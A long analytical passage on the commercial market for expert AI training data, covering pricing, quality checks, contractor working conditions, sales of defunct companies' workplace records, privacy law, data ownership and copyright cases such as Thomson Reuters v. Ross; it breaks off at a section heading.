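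The hourly and per-task prices agree fairly well. Ten hours on a rubric at $75 an hour costs $750, and a supplier that keeps a third of the price would charge the lab about $1,125. The higher Chinese prices overlap with the American range, but 50 yuan can buy at most a few minutes of a doctor's time.

Two founders told Barber and Denain separately that data sold exclusively to one lab costs four to five times as much as data the supplier may also sell to others. A supplier that sells non-exclusively therefore needs at least four or five buyers to earn the same amount. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen companies buy in bulk, so non-exclusive data earns more only if nearly all of them buy it, or if smaller customers do too.

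The price of a task also looks different next to the cost of using it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that cost for a model that makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

If a lab uses a task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. Suppose, for illustration, that half of $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. Including computing, each sound task then costs $5,200 from the cheaper supplier and about $3,800 from the more expensive one.

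Mechanize sells environments and wants labs to buy costly ones. Its estimate assumes a price of $15 per million tokens, which is probably more than a lab pays to run its own model, and the five uses are a guess. But even if the computing cost only $500, buying cheap tasks would save little. Each sound one would cost $1,400, compared with about $1,670 for a sound costly one, so the choice would depend on how much harm a faulty task does to the model.

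### Why quality is hard to buy

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. This is a serious problem for expert data. A lawyer's rubric may fit on one page, and a lab that has read it can have a model write variations. 硅星人 reports that labs turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 this way, so a supplier can hardly sell the same customer a second batch on the same branch of law.

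Suppliers therefore show small samples, from which the lab can learn little about the rest of the batch. Even a lab that reads everything may not know how valuable the tasks are, because that depends on what a model learns from them. Z Finance reports that one lab may find a batch useful while another finds it useless. The second lab's model may already have been able to do the tasks.

The most direct check is trial training, which engineers call ablation. The lab trains two copies of the same model, one with the new batch and one without, and keeps everything else the same. It then measures the batch's contribution by comparing how the two copies perform on tasks that neither has seen.

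In practice the difference is often too small to detect. If both copies pass about half of a 200-task test, chance alone can easily separate their scores by up to 10 percentage points. With 2,000 tasks, that margin falls to about 3 points. Comparing the copies task by task narrows it somewhat, but a lab with dozens of suppliers can't run a large test on every batch. Labs often try a batch on a very small model instead, or just read some of it. A batch can also raise the score because it resembles the test, without making the model much better at the work.

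If trial training on a supplier's data shows no gain, the lab can refuse to buy from that supplier again. Z Finance describes Chinese labs testing suppliers one by one and permanently excluding those whose data doesn't help. The threat of exclusion matters most to companies that need repeat business, and does little to restrain the founders who told Z Finance that they had no particular technical advantage and were giving the business six months while budgets were generous.

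In one purchase that went badly wrong, a leading lab in Beijing ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan an item, and a regional firm passed it on again at 12 to 15 yuan. Students in college dormitories did the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, or 3 to 6 percent of what the lab had paid.

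Labs usually check only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery. According to Z Finance, contractors in this trade polish the first 5 percent and fill the rest with text from a script. This works only if the lab checks the items at the front. A reader who knew enough law or medicine to recognise filler would almost certainly find some in ten items picked at random. Paying a doctor to do this for an afternoon would have cost little compared with a 5-million-yuan order.

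Z Finance took the story of the order from 硅星人's reporting, so there is only one account of it, and that account doesn't identify the lab. Both outlets also rely heavily on unnamed insiders for their reports of other abuses, which include putting experts' names on machine-written data and promising shares to people who influence a lab's purchases. How common these abuses are is unknown.

Suppliers that sell both evaluations and training data have a conflict of interest, which is easier to document because they describe it openly. Scale AI sells evaluations partly in the hope that labs will see where their models are weak and buy the missing data from it. Z Finance claims that some Chinese firms go further by using unfairly strict graders or joining unrelated tasks into one very long task, then selling practice material to the labs that score badly.

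American suppliers have trouble with machine-written work too, partly because of their own deadlines. After the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, one retail expert turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help write problems that chatbots couldn't solve. A founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. The environments can be poor as well. A lab researcher complained of many useless, buggy website copies that developers had let an AI write.

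### What the work is like

Pay varies widely. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month from training AI, and a former freelance journalist, Katya, whose first Mercor project felt "like having a real job". An Ivy League PhD quoted by Futurism applied for Mercor work at $55 an hour, much more than she had earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. Mahapatra says the specialists he hires want to pay tuition fees or earn something extra. People in that position welcome a few well-paid weeks and are less affected by the uncertainty.

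Unpredictable work and pay matter a great deal to people who depend on the income. Mercor paused the project of a worker named Katya two days after she joined, then cancelled it, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. On her next project, tasks appeared with half an hour's notice and hundreds of people competed to claim them. When work resumed on a project much like her first, the work was more demanding and paid $8 an hour less.

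The largest reported case involved video tagging for Meta. The work needed no professional knowledge, though one of the workers was a graphic designer in her fifties. Mercor ended the project, whose chat channel had about 5,000 members, in November 2025. It soon invited workers to a new project called Nova, which they found was the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. 周 reports that a Mercor spokesperson called the coverage inaccurate, and that Foody later said the recruitment material had described the original project as temporary.

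On many hourly projects, software called Insightful records what workers do on their computers and can take screenshots. Mercor's published policy requires a person to review the evidence before any hours are deducted. Workers told Dzieza that they feared dismissal for going over the target time, so some stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. A worker paid $50 an hour who needs eight hours for a task with a limit of three and a half earns about $22 for each hour worked.

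Several lawsuits challenge these practices. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. Workers had already brought similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI was settling. The workers argue that they are legally employees because the companies control their work so closely. If the courts agree, suppliers could owe overtime pay and breaks, and keeping thousands of people waiting for the next order would no longer be free. Mercor describes the work as project-based and says many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job.

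Confidentiality further weakens the experts' bargaining position. They often don't know which lab they are working for, and if they find out, they aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. An expert who has spent a year writing excellent rubrics therefore has little evidence to show the next supplier when asking for higher pay.

Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk to him. Futurism cites a broader study by the labour researcher Tim Newman, which found that about 86 percent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. That study covers data workers in general, so its findings may not apply to the lawyers and doctors at the top of the pay range.

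Even steady work can run out as the models improve. A man with a master's degree in linguistics wrote three or four rubrics a week for most of a year. By late 2025 he was lucky to finish one a week, because the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language he chose. The project ended, the new listings were for medical experts, teachers and human-resources managers, and five months later he still had no work.

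## Records of real work as training data

Labs also buy records of people's ordinary work. According to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models of share offerings and buyouts as training data. A bank could instead sell the financial models its staff had built for real deals, along with their emails arguing over them.

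Training data made to order comes with instructions, a clean answer and usually a rubric. Records of real work lack these, but they include wrong turns, interruptions and sometimes the consequences of the work.

Programmers have kept records of this kind for years. A code repository links a problem report to the attempted fixes, the reviewers' comments and the tests that show whether the fix works. Many repositories are public, so APEX-SWE could start from real bugs and their fixes, but most professions keep no such public record.

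Private repositories add to the material available in public ones. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) gives as examples changes that programmers later reversed and a ticket (a logged request or fault report) that explains an odd workaround. In December 2025 the supplier Turing announced Project Lazarus, which buys the repositories, design documents, test logs and internal wikis of defunct startups.

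### From a ticket to a graded task

In a hypothetical example, a hospital pays a software company $50 a month for each of 40 users. On 10 March it cancels 12 of the subscriptions, but the company bills it for all 40 in April and May, and the hospital complains. The contract requires 60 days' notice, so the account manager drafts a reply refusing a credit. A colleague in finance then mentions in the company chat that a side letter cut this customer's notice to ten days. The revised reply gives a credit of 12 × $50 × 2 = $1,200.

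| Record | What it contains | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The hospital's complaint | The prompt |
| Contract, side letter, invoices | The terms and the charges | Input files |
| Chat thread | The reminder about the side letter | A criterion: the reply applies the ten-day notice period (5 points) |
| First draft | A refusal based on 60 days' notice | A penalty: the reply refuses a credit (minus 5 points) |
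| Revised reply | A credit of $1,200 | The reference answer, and an amount that a program can check |

Whoever prepares the task has to recreate the situation when the ticket arrived. They include the contract and invoices but leave out the chat and both drafts. A later message left in the files would reveal the answer, as the stored code history did in Xiaomi's environments.

Captured records reduce the expert's work, but someone competent still has to check that the revised reply was right, because companies send mistaken letters and sometimes give credits just to keep a customer happy. The record may also have gaps for the expert to fill. If the colleague had mentioned the side letter by phone, the files would show a refusal followed by a credit, with no reason for the change.

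Task builders depend on the links between systems. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives an example in which a ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution and the repository stores the code change. The content of the records matters as well as the amount. Nick Heiner, who leads work on training environments at Surge AI, says that a Slack archive full of varied, detailed conversations can be more valuable than everything another firm has in its chat, email and calendars.

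That remark comes from an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). According to the article, no company has released tests comparing training on real-world records with the alternatives. The main evidence that these records are useful is therefore that labs and suppliers pay for them.

### Buying from companies that are closing

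The trade in work records developed around failed startups. A company that is closing no longer needs to hide its methods from competitors or worry about losing customers, and its founders want to recover some money. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork of shutting companies down, launched a platform called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell their data. It had handled nearly 100 such deals over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Forbes figures cited by TechSpot. By October it had handled more than 150, and 47 percent of its shutdowns included a sale of code or data.

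Keelan Miskell received about $25,000 for the code of the crypto startup he founded and expected roughly $15,000 more for its documents and messages. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, tickets and emails, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

Mercor has offered more. In late June 2026 the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot, a maker of sales software, was buying it. Eight days later, Cailian Press reports, Mercor offered the founder up to $300,000 by email for Warmly's Slack messages, code history, project records, files and meeting transcripts. He refused that offer and several similar ones. Warmly was still operating and had a new owner, so it had more to lose than a startup in liquidation.

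Protege, a data broker, helps organisations work out which of their records they can sell and finds buyers for them. According to 财联社, Protege had handled deals worth at least $100 million in 2026 by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Only some of these deals involve records of office work, as The Information reports that Protege has also dealt in medical laboratory results and football footage.

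The largest known sale of workplace records followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a $10 million bid, beating Mercor's $7.5 million. The archive included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 30 million lines of code. It excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). SmarterArticles cites a November court filing with much higher counts, including 1.9 billion emails.

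Even using the lower message counts, Google paid less than two cents a message. Labs pay $200 to $2,000 for a finished task with its grader, so most of the cost of using such an archive probably comes from finding the few episodes worth turning into tasks and preparing them.

Brokers now approach healthy companies too. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), brokers offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files in pitches that WIRED reviewed. They also claimed that labs were spending more than $45 billion on private data, but they were trying to make a sale, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of about $10 billion for the whole expert data industry in 2025. Smaller businesses get offers as well, judging by The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*, which is about heating and air conditioning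 installers. In June 2026, Google itself invited some Android developers to sell it the code of their apps and abandoned projects, telling them they would keep their rights and could sell the same code elsewhere.

### Recording employees and buying their past work

An employer can also record its own staff. In April 2026 Meta started the Model Capability Initiative, which logged employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train its models. Most employees had to take part. Unlike an email archive, such logs show which menu someone opened, what they typed and where they backtracked, so they resemble the trajectories that labs use to train agents.

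In June, employees discovered that people across the company could see data from the programme, including private conversations, transcripts and performance information, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme while it investigated. It gave no date for a restart, and it is unclear whether the recording has resumed. The leak involved no outside buyer or hacker. A log of everything people do at work contains sensitive material from the first day, so the employer has to restrict access before it starts recording.

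Labs and suppliers can also get work records directly from workers rather than through employers. OpenAI reportedly asked contractors in 2026 to upload work from past jobs. Mercor has offered to pay people for their earlier production work, including 3D scenes with camera and motion data. Mishra (2026), in *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI*, notes that confidentiality agreements and intellectual property law probably protect many such files. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026) describes how an AI company approached a journalist.

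Foody argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. Even if he is right, that argument doesn't cover work files. A banker who has left a firm can usually explain how to value a company, but she may not be free to share the valuation she prepared for a client. If she is asked to remove the confidential parts first, she has to decide what is confidential, and she gets paid if the file is accepted. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor has also looked for startup founders and technology chiefs who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". This is safer because such a person may have the authority to agree.

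### Whose permission one email thread needs

Suppose the software company in the example wants to sell the thread about the hospital's bill. The account manager wrote most of it. It includes the name of the hospital's purchasing manager, the news that he is retiring in June, and a quote from the side letter.

In the United States, an employer generally owns what its staff write for work, so the account manager's permission is often unnecessary. Privacy law can still give her a say, depending on where she lives. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a work email that identifies her is her personal data. Her employer needs a legal ground to sell it, must tell her about the sale, and can't simply put data it collected for one purpose to an incompatible use. Her consent would be a weak ground, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The United States has no general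 federal law of this kind. California gives employees of larger businesses some rights over the sale of their data, but Washington state law lets an employer treat emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal", in the words of state representative Mary Fosse.

The purchasing manager has the same European privacy rights as the account manager, even though he has never worked for the seller. The hospital itself relies on confidentiality. Business contracts commonly allow each side to use the other's information only for the purposes of the contract and forbid passing it on without agreement. Training somebody else's model is unlikely to be one of those purposes. Lawyers and doctors also owe each client or patient a further duty of confidentiality, which their employer can't waive by signing a contract with a data broker.

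Trade-secret law protects the companies more than the people. It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The software company's pricing may qualify, but the company may lose that protection if it sells the thread without strict conditions. The side letter may be partly the hospital's secret. A lab can be liable if it acquires a secret that it knows, or should know, the seller had no right to disclose. This is the main legal danger in accepting files from people's past jobs.

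If the software company goes bankrupt, a court can sell its property, but the sale doesn't cancel the hospital's rights. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) makes the same point about customer records in Europe, where a defunct company can't sell what it never had a right to. The special American bankruptcy rules on selling personal information were written for people who buy things from the bankrupt company for personal use, and they don't protect its staff in the same way.

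This was the main complaint of the Association of Flight Attendants, the union that objected to the Spirit sale. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union argued the deal's privacy terms were aimed at consumers, while most of the data concerned employees. The union asked the court to have everything that could identify a person removed, but not to stop the sale. Google replied that it had no interest in personal information and that a third party would remove it before delivery.

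A company that sells its work records usually does so without asking anyone else for permission. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that workers often don't know about the sales.

### Why removing names may not be enough

To keep the hospital thread useful, the seller would replace the account manager's name with the same code, say Employee 4471, in the ticket, the chat and both drafts. A former colleague who remembers the dispute would recognize Employee 4471 and could read everything else she wrote. A new code for each message would prevent this, but it would break the chain from which the task was built. The union raised this problem about Spirit's records. Captain Compliance's *Google Bids $10 Million for Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data to Train AI* explains that the sale agreement required keeping the links between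 datasets, which could allow someone to reconstruct information about individuals or small groups.

European law makes a similar distinction. Data with codes instead of names is still personal data for anyone who can reasonably work out who the people are, and only data that no longer identifies anyone is exempt.

Removing names also doesn't protect confidential information. The edited record still contains the hospital's confidential ten-day notice period, which would be useful to a competitor who could guess which hospital it was.

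Training creates another way for private information to leak. Leading models could reproduce bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified word for word, so a model might also reproduce a passage from a private email. This is much less likely for one message among a billion than for those fixes, which were public and had probably appeared in the training text many times. Still, a buyer's promise not to identify anyone doesn't bind the people who use its model.

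Google accepted stricter terms than it had first offered. It agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents, and to have an independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, review the data after names were removed. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November 2026 and the judge approved the sale on 17 November. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reports that the terms require anyone who buys access from Google to follow the same rules. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy startup, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data once people copy, license or steal it. He sells protection against that risk, but his objection is reasonable.

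Employees of a 20-person startup don't have a union with lawyers or the support of 121 federal lawmakers, as Spirit's flight attendants did. A Washington state bill, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would forbid employers to sell workplace records even with the names removed, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). The bill had not passed as of early December.

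Suppliers answer that sellers control what they share and that software removes sensitive information. Mercor's *Enterprise AI meets human intelligence* promises that selling data is always opt-in. Mercor's *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* adds that the seller chooses which systems and kinds of data to include before any data is transferred, and that Mercor's software neutralises more than 60 types of sensitive identifier "while preserving business context and structure". SimpleClosure also says it removes personal information before licensing, according to TechSpot.

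These are sensible precautions, but the company chooses whether to opt in, while the account manager and the hospital get no choice. The context that Mercor preserves could also let a former colleague recognise the dispute. An outside test, in which people who know the business try to identify colleagues in a sample, would measure the risk better than a count of identifier types.

### Customers' data and the labs' own terms

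A lab that sells its model to a business sees much of that business's work without buying an archive. OpenAI and Anthropic have long told business customers that they don't train on a customer's data unless that customer agrees. Consumer products often train on conversations unless the user opts out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few rules directly govern what companies do with consumers' conversations, so the companies' own promises matter a lot.

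In March 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, changed its terms so that it could train on what individual users do with its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out. It also said that it doesn't train on private repository content "at rest", but that promise doesn't cover code that Copilot reads while an individual is working on it. If an employee uses a personal account for company work, GitHub may therefore train on code that the company's own contract would otherwise protect.

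Customers who opt in to sharing their data generally get a modest benefit in return. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers free daily usage if they shared their traffic. The shared data may also make the model better at their kind of work, but every competitor that uses the same model would benefit too.

Some investors and executives think businesses underestimate what they are handing over. Tunguz, an investor, points out that older business software kept records in a database only the customer could reach, whereas a vendor can feed the record of an AI session back into its model. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, compares today's businesses with the media companies he once begged not to hand over their advertising space. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also warned enterprises that labs are taking their know-how (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune),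 though Microsoft would gain if businesses kept more of their AI work on its cloud. None of the three shows that a lab has broken a promise not to train on business data.

A business with good records can keep them and train its own model instead. Foody says the usual route is to start from a capable open-weight model and add post-training, at a fraction of a lab's cost. The business then benefits from its records without showing them to a lab, and nobody can cut off its access to the model. Nolan mentions that companies had already begun to think about relying on more than one vendor because the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models. Mercor will help with the training, but it also sells to labs, and Foody says that what it learns in one line of work makes it better at the other. A cautious customer would want the contract to define what that learning includes.

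For a large, healthy company, a one-time fee of $1.8 million is small compared with the risk of losing a client whose emails it sold. The companies with the most valuable records therefore have the least reason to sell at current prices, and labs will probably keep getting most of their archives from small or bankrupt firms.

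## Who owns expert data: the expert, the supplier or the buyer

A rubric written to order has a simpler history than a workplace email thread. But owning expert data can mean any of five things, and no single party necessarily has all five.

In its *Contract Lawyer* listing, Mercor seeks lawyers in the United States to write realistic contracts, mark them up as a senior lawyer would and set objective criteria for grading AI contract reviews. Suppose one of these lawyers writes a rubric for a supplier, and the supplier sells copies to two labs.

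| Kind of control | What it allows | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Selling or licensing the rubric | The supplier, because the lawyer signed over her rights |
| Possession of the file | Training on it | The two labs |
| The right to stop others | Blocking its use in court | A legal publisher, if the lawyer copied its wording |
| Knowledge of how to make more | Writing the next, harder rubric | The lawyer |
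| Access to the people who can | Hiring her and others like her | A staffing firm that found her for the supplier |

One party often has several of these. The supplier, for example, could also sue anyone who copied the file without paying. But title and possession lose their value fastest. Once the model always passes the task, the lab needs new rubrics, so it needs the lawyer or someone who can find her.

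### What experts sign away

Under American copyright law, a freelancer owns the copyright in what she writes unless she gives it up in writing, so suppliers have contractors sign an agreement assigning their rights before they start. Mercor calls its version a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement and says that it protects the client's intellectual property and data.

Mercor's contractors can read every agreement before they sign it, including the clauses on intellectual property, non-competition and exclusivity, but they can't change the terms. They can only accept them or turn down the work. Mercor says it uses the same terms for everyone "to ensure fairness and consistency".

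Mercor treats most of what she handles as confidential, including project materials, client information and prompts, and forbids contractors to post it publicly or put it into other companies' tools. She can say on LinkedIn that she worked as a contractor, but she can't show anyone the rubric. She can still use what she knows about contracts, and probably the general skill of writing criteria that a model can grade against. It is less clear whether she may reuse a particular trick she learned from a client's instructions.

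Mercor's *Terms of service* forbids a worker to work "directly or indirectly" for any organisation Mercor introduced her to, during the engagement and for two years afterwards, unless Mercor consents. The document is undated, and newer agreements may have replaced it. The ban doesn't mention rival suppliers, but if she joined Surge AI and its project turned out to be for a lab Mercor had introduced her to, she might be working for that lab indirectly. Experts often don't know which lab they are working for, so she could break this rule without having any way to find out.

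Mercor probably couldn't enforce the ban, because California, where the company is based, voids most agreements that stop people from practising their trade. The ban may still discourage contractors who don't know the law or can't afford a court challenge.

Experts can also sell work they already own. In one reposted listing, Mercor offers to license people's own documents, excluding anything that belongs to an employer, is confidential or is under someone else's copyright. An expert who licenses a document can keep ownership of it and, unless the licence is exclusive, license it to other buyers. She can do neither with a rubric that she wrote to order and assigned.

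### Three ways to sell the same work

Suppliers and labs rarely publish their contracts. The usual arrangements differ mainly in who can use the finished file.

| | Exclusive order | Off-the-shelf data | Data the client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Usually the lab | Supplier | Client business |
| Possession | Lab, and the supplier unless it must delete its copy | Supplier and every buyer | Client business |
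| Right to stop others | Lab | Supplier | Client business |
| Knowledge of how to make more | Supplier and experts | Supplier and experts | Supplier, experts and the client's staff |
| Access to experts | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, plus the client's own staff |

The third column describes what Mercor offers ordinary businesses. The client keeps the data and the platform, which Foody presents as a way for companies to own their intelligence. Ownership is a little more complicated, because the client starts from an open-weight model that someone else made. Under Scale AI's *Product Terms*, a customer owns the model it has fine-tuned with its own materials, subject to Scale's rights in the base model and any restrictions set by third parties.

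The bottom two rows hardly change between arrangements. A lab that pays four or five times as much for exclusive data gets the first three kinds of control but not the other two. The supplier can still hire the same lawyer to write a different rubric on the same point for another lab, unless the contract also limits the supplier's later work.

### Why a finished rubric can serve everyone

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The lawyer's rubric is non-rival because a second lab can train on it without reducing what the first lab has. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that consumers should own the data about themselves, because firms that own it may not share it with one another.

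Their simple model has N products, such as makes of self-driving car. Each product's output depends on its firm's labour and on data, and every use of a product creates more data. The amount available to a firm is

data = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × output

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is how much its own data matters compared with theirs. Take ten products, full use of a firm's own data and α = 0.5. Without sharing, the bracket equals 0.5. With full sharing it equals 5.5, which means eleven times as much data for each unit of output. How much this helps depends on η, the importance of data in production. If η is 0.1, each firm's output rises by about 31 percent with no extra labour. (These values are illustrative.)

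A firm may still refuse to share its data, because the data would help a competitor replace it. Jones and Tonetti call this fear of creative destruction, and in their fuller model it leads firms to sell less data than would be best for everyone. Consumers who own their data don't have that fear. They weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many firms at once, and in most of the numerical examples the result is close to the best possible.

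Initial ownership matters in this model only because Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one firm. If everyone could bargain freely, firms and consumers would reach the same arrangement whoever owned the data at the start, a result known as the Coase theorem. When Mercor's contractors sign over their rights, they make almost exactly the commitment that Jones and Tonetti assume consumers can't make.

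The model also fits rubrics poorly because it treats data as a by-product of driving or shopping, which exists whether or not anyone pays for it. A rubric exists only because someone paid a lawyer for ten hours of work. Professional time is a rival good, meaning that it gets used up, and Jones and Tonetti give an accountant's hour as an example. If every lab could use every rubric as soon as it was finished, each would have a reason to wait for another to order it. Records taken from workplaces fit the model better, because people produce them in the course of other work.

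The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The objection has some force for expert data. Any number of labs can use the same file, but a private test question becomes much less useful to its owner once a rival has trained on it.

The paper therefore supports the narrower claim that keeping a rubric from other labs, once someone has paid for it, wastes part of its value. Suppliers recover some of that value by selling data off the shelf. The paper gives little reason to forbid exclusive orders, which may be the only way to get some of the work done.

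### Copyright, database rights and secrecy

Copyright covers the words of a rubric but not the legal knowledge in them. A lab that has read the criterion "It warns that the contract renews automatically unless the client gives notice" can have a model express the same test in other words. Some criteria are so short that they can hardly be written another way, and the doctrine of merger then denies protection to their wording too. A long rubric with an original choice of criteria and weights has a stronger claim to copyright than any single line in it. Parts that a model wrote without enough human direction have no copyright in the United States.

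European law adds a separate right for databases, which lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part. Makers qualify by investing in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In 2004 the EU's highest court held, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that money spent on creating the contents doesn't count. This weakens claims over expert data, because most of the money is spent on creating it. A firm that collects and checks existing records has a stronger case than one that commissions new rubrics. American suppliers generally don't qualify, because the right is limited to makers based in the EU.

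Trade-secret law suits expert data better than the other two options. It can cover the substance of a rubric as well as its wording, as long as everyone who has the file keeps it confidential. It does not protect against a rival that hires its own lawyer and independently arrives at similar criteria.

Scale AI relied on this law when it sued Mercor in San Francisco on 3 September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleged that Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, copied more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleged that he met Foody while still working for Scale.

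Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha replied that the company had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the drive. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), he said Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files, and Scale answered that this would destroy evidence. Public reports show no ruling or settlement as of early December 2026.

The suit centred on documents about customers. Knowing what a lab wants next helps a supplier win the next order, so it may be worth more to the supplier than any batch of rubrics already delivered.

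Hiring a rival's employees does not by itself prove theft. In February 2026 federal judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking secrets through former xAI staff, but she gave xAI a chance to amend its claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI. A supplier that loses its best project managers to a rival therefore needs evidence about files or instructions, which Scale says it has.

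### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The most important copyright case for expert data began with training material made to order. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free to use, but the headnotes added to them by Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, are not. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and that Ross then turned to a supplier.

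In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes about 25,000 memos that the supplier, LegalEase, wrote for Ross with help from a subcontractor. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. In today's terms, Ross had ordered graded expert data, and its program learned from the labels which passages answer a question.

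The writers used thousands of headnotes to make the questions easier to frame. One headnote defined originality as independent creation with "some minimal degree of creativity". According to the District of Delaware's trial ruling, the memo's question was whether originality means this, phrased in nearly the same words. The trial judge reviewed 2,830 headnotes and found that for 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

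The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had set out to compete with it directly. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. On 2 December the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court. Even if the Supreme Court declines to hear it, the trial court still has to decide whether some of the copyrights have expired.

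Critics think the court protected too much. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of companies that filed a brief supporting Ross, argued that individual headnotes either lack originality or merge with the legal idea they state. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also says the court got merger wrong. Westlaw's guidelines tell editors to follow the court's language in general and to stay within 800 characters where possible. That leaves editors limited room for invention, so the critics have a point about the plainest headnotes.

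The ruling both helps suppliers and puts them at risk. If a headnote is original enough for copyright, a lawyer's rubric very likely is too, and the supplier that owns it could sue a competitor that trained on a copy. But an expert who copies from a textbook or a subscription service to finish a task on time exposes the buyer to a copyright claim. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that LegalEase's copying counted as its own. A lab can ask a supplier to cover its losses, but it can recover only as much as the supplier can pay.

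The ruling may not apply to every lab. Ross's system returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and Ross sold it as a substitute for the product it had copied from. In 2025 two trial judges in California found that training general models on books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. A general-purpose model that also answers legal questions falls somewhere between those cases and Ross.

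### What labs have to disclose

An expert or publisher who suspects that a lab has used their work can't learn much from the disclosure laws. The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, including in post-training. Under the Commission's template for this summary, a lab must say whether it used private datasets obtained from third parties and describe them in general terms, but it doesn't have to name any that aren't already publicly known.

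California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including data used for fine-tuning. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, a rough count of the data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the datasets. Developers can answer for their datasets as a whole, and companies have interpreted "summary" loosely.

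The entry for the lawyer's rubric might be a phrase such as "data licensed from third parties". Neither law requires a lab to publish the price, whether the order was exclusive, or how many lawyers worked on it and on what terms. The lawyer would need these facts to judge whether her fee was fair. Publishing them would also show rivals which professions a lab is working on, so labs have an understandable reason to resist.

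### Do experts deserve a continuing share?

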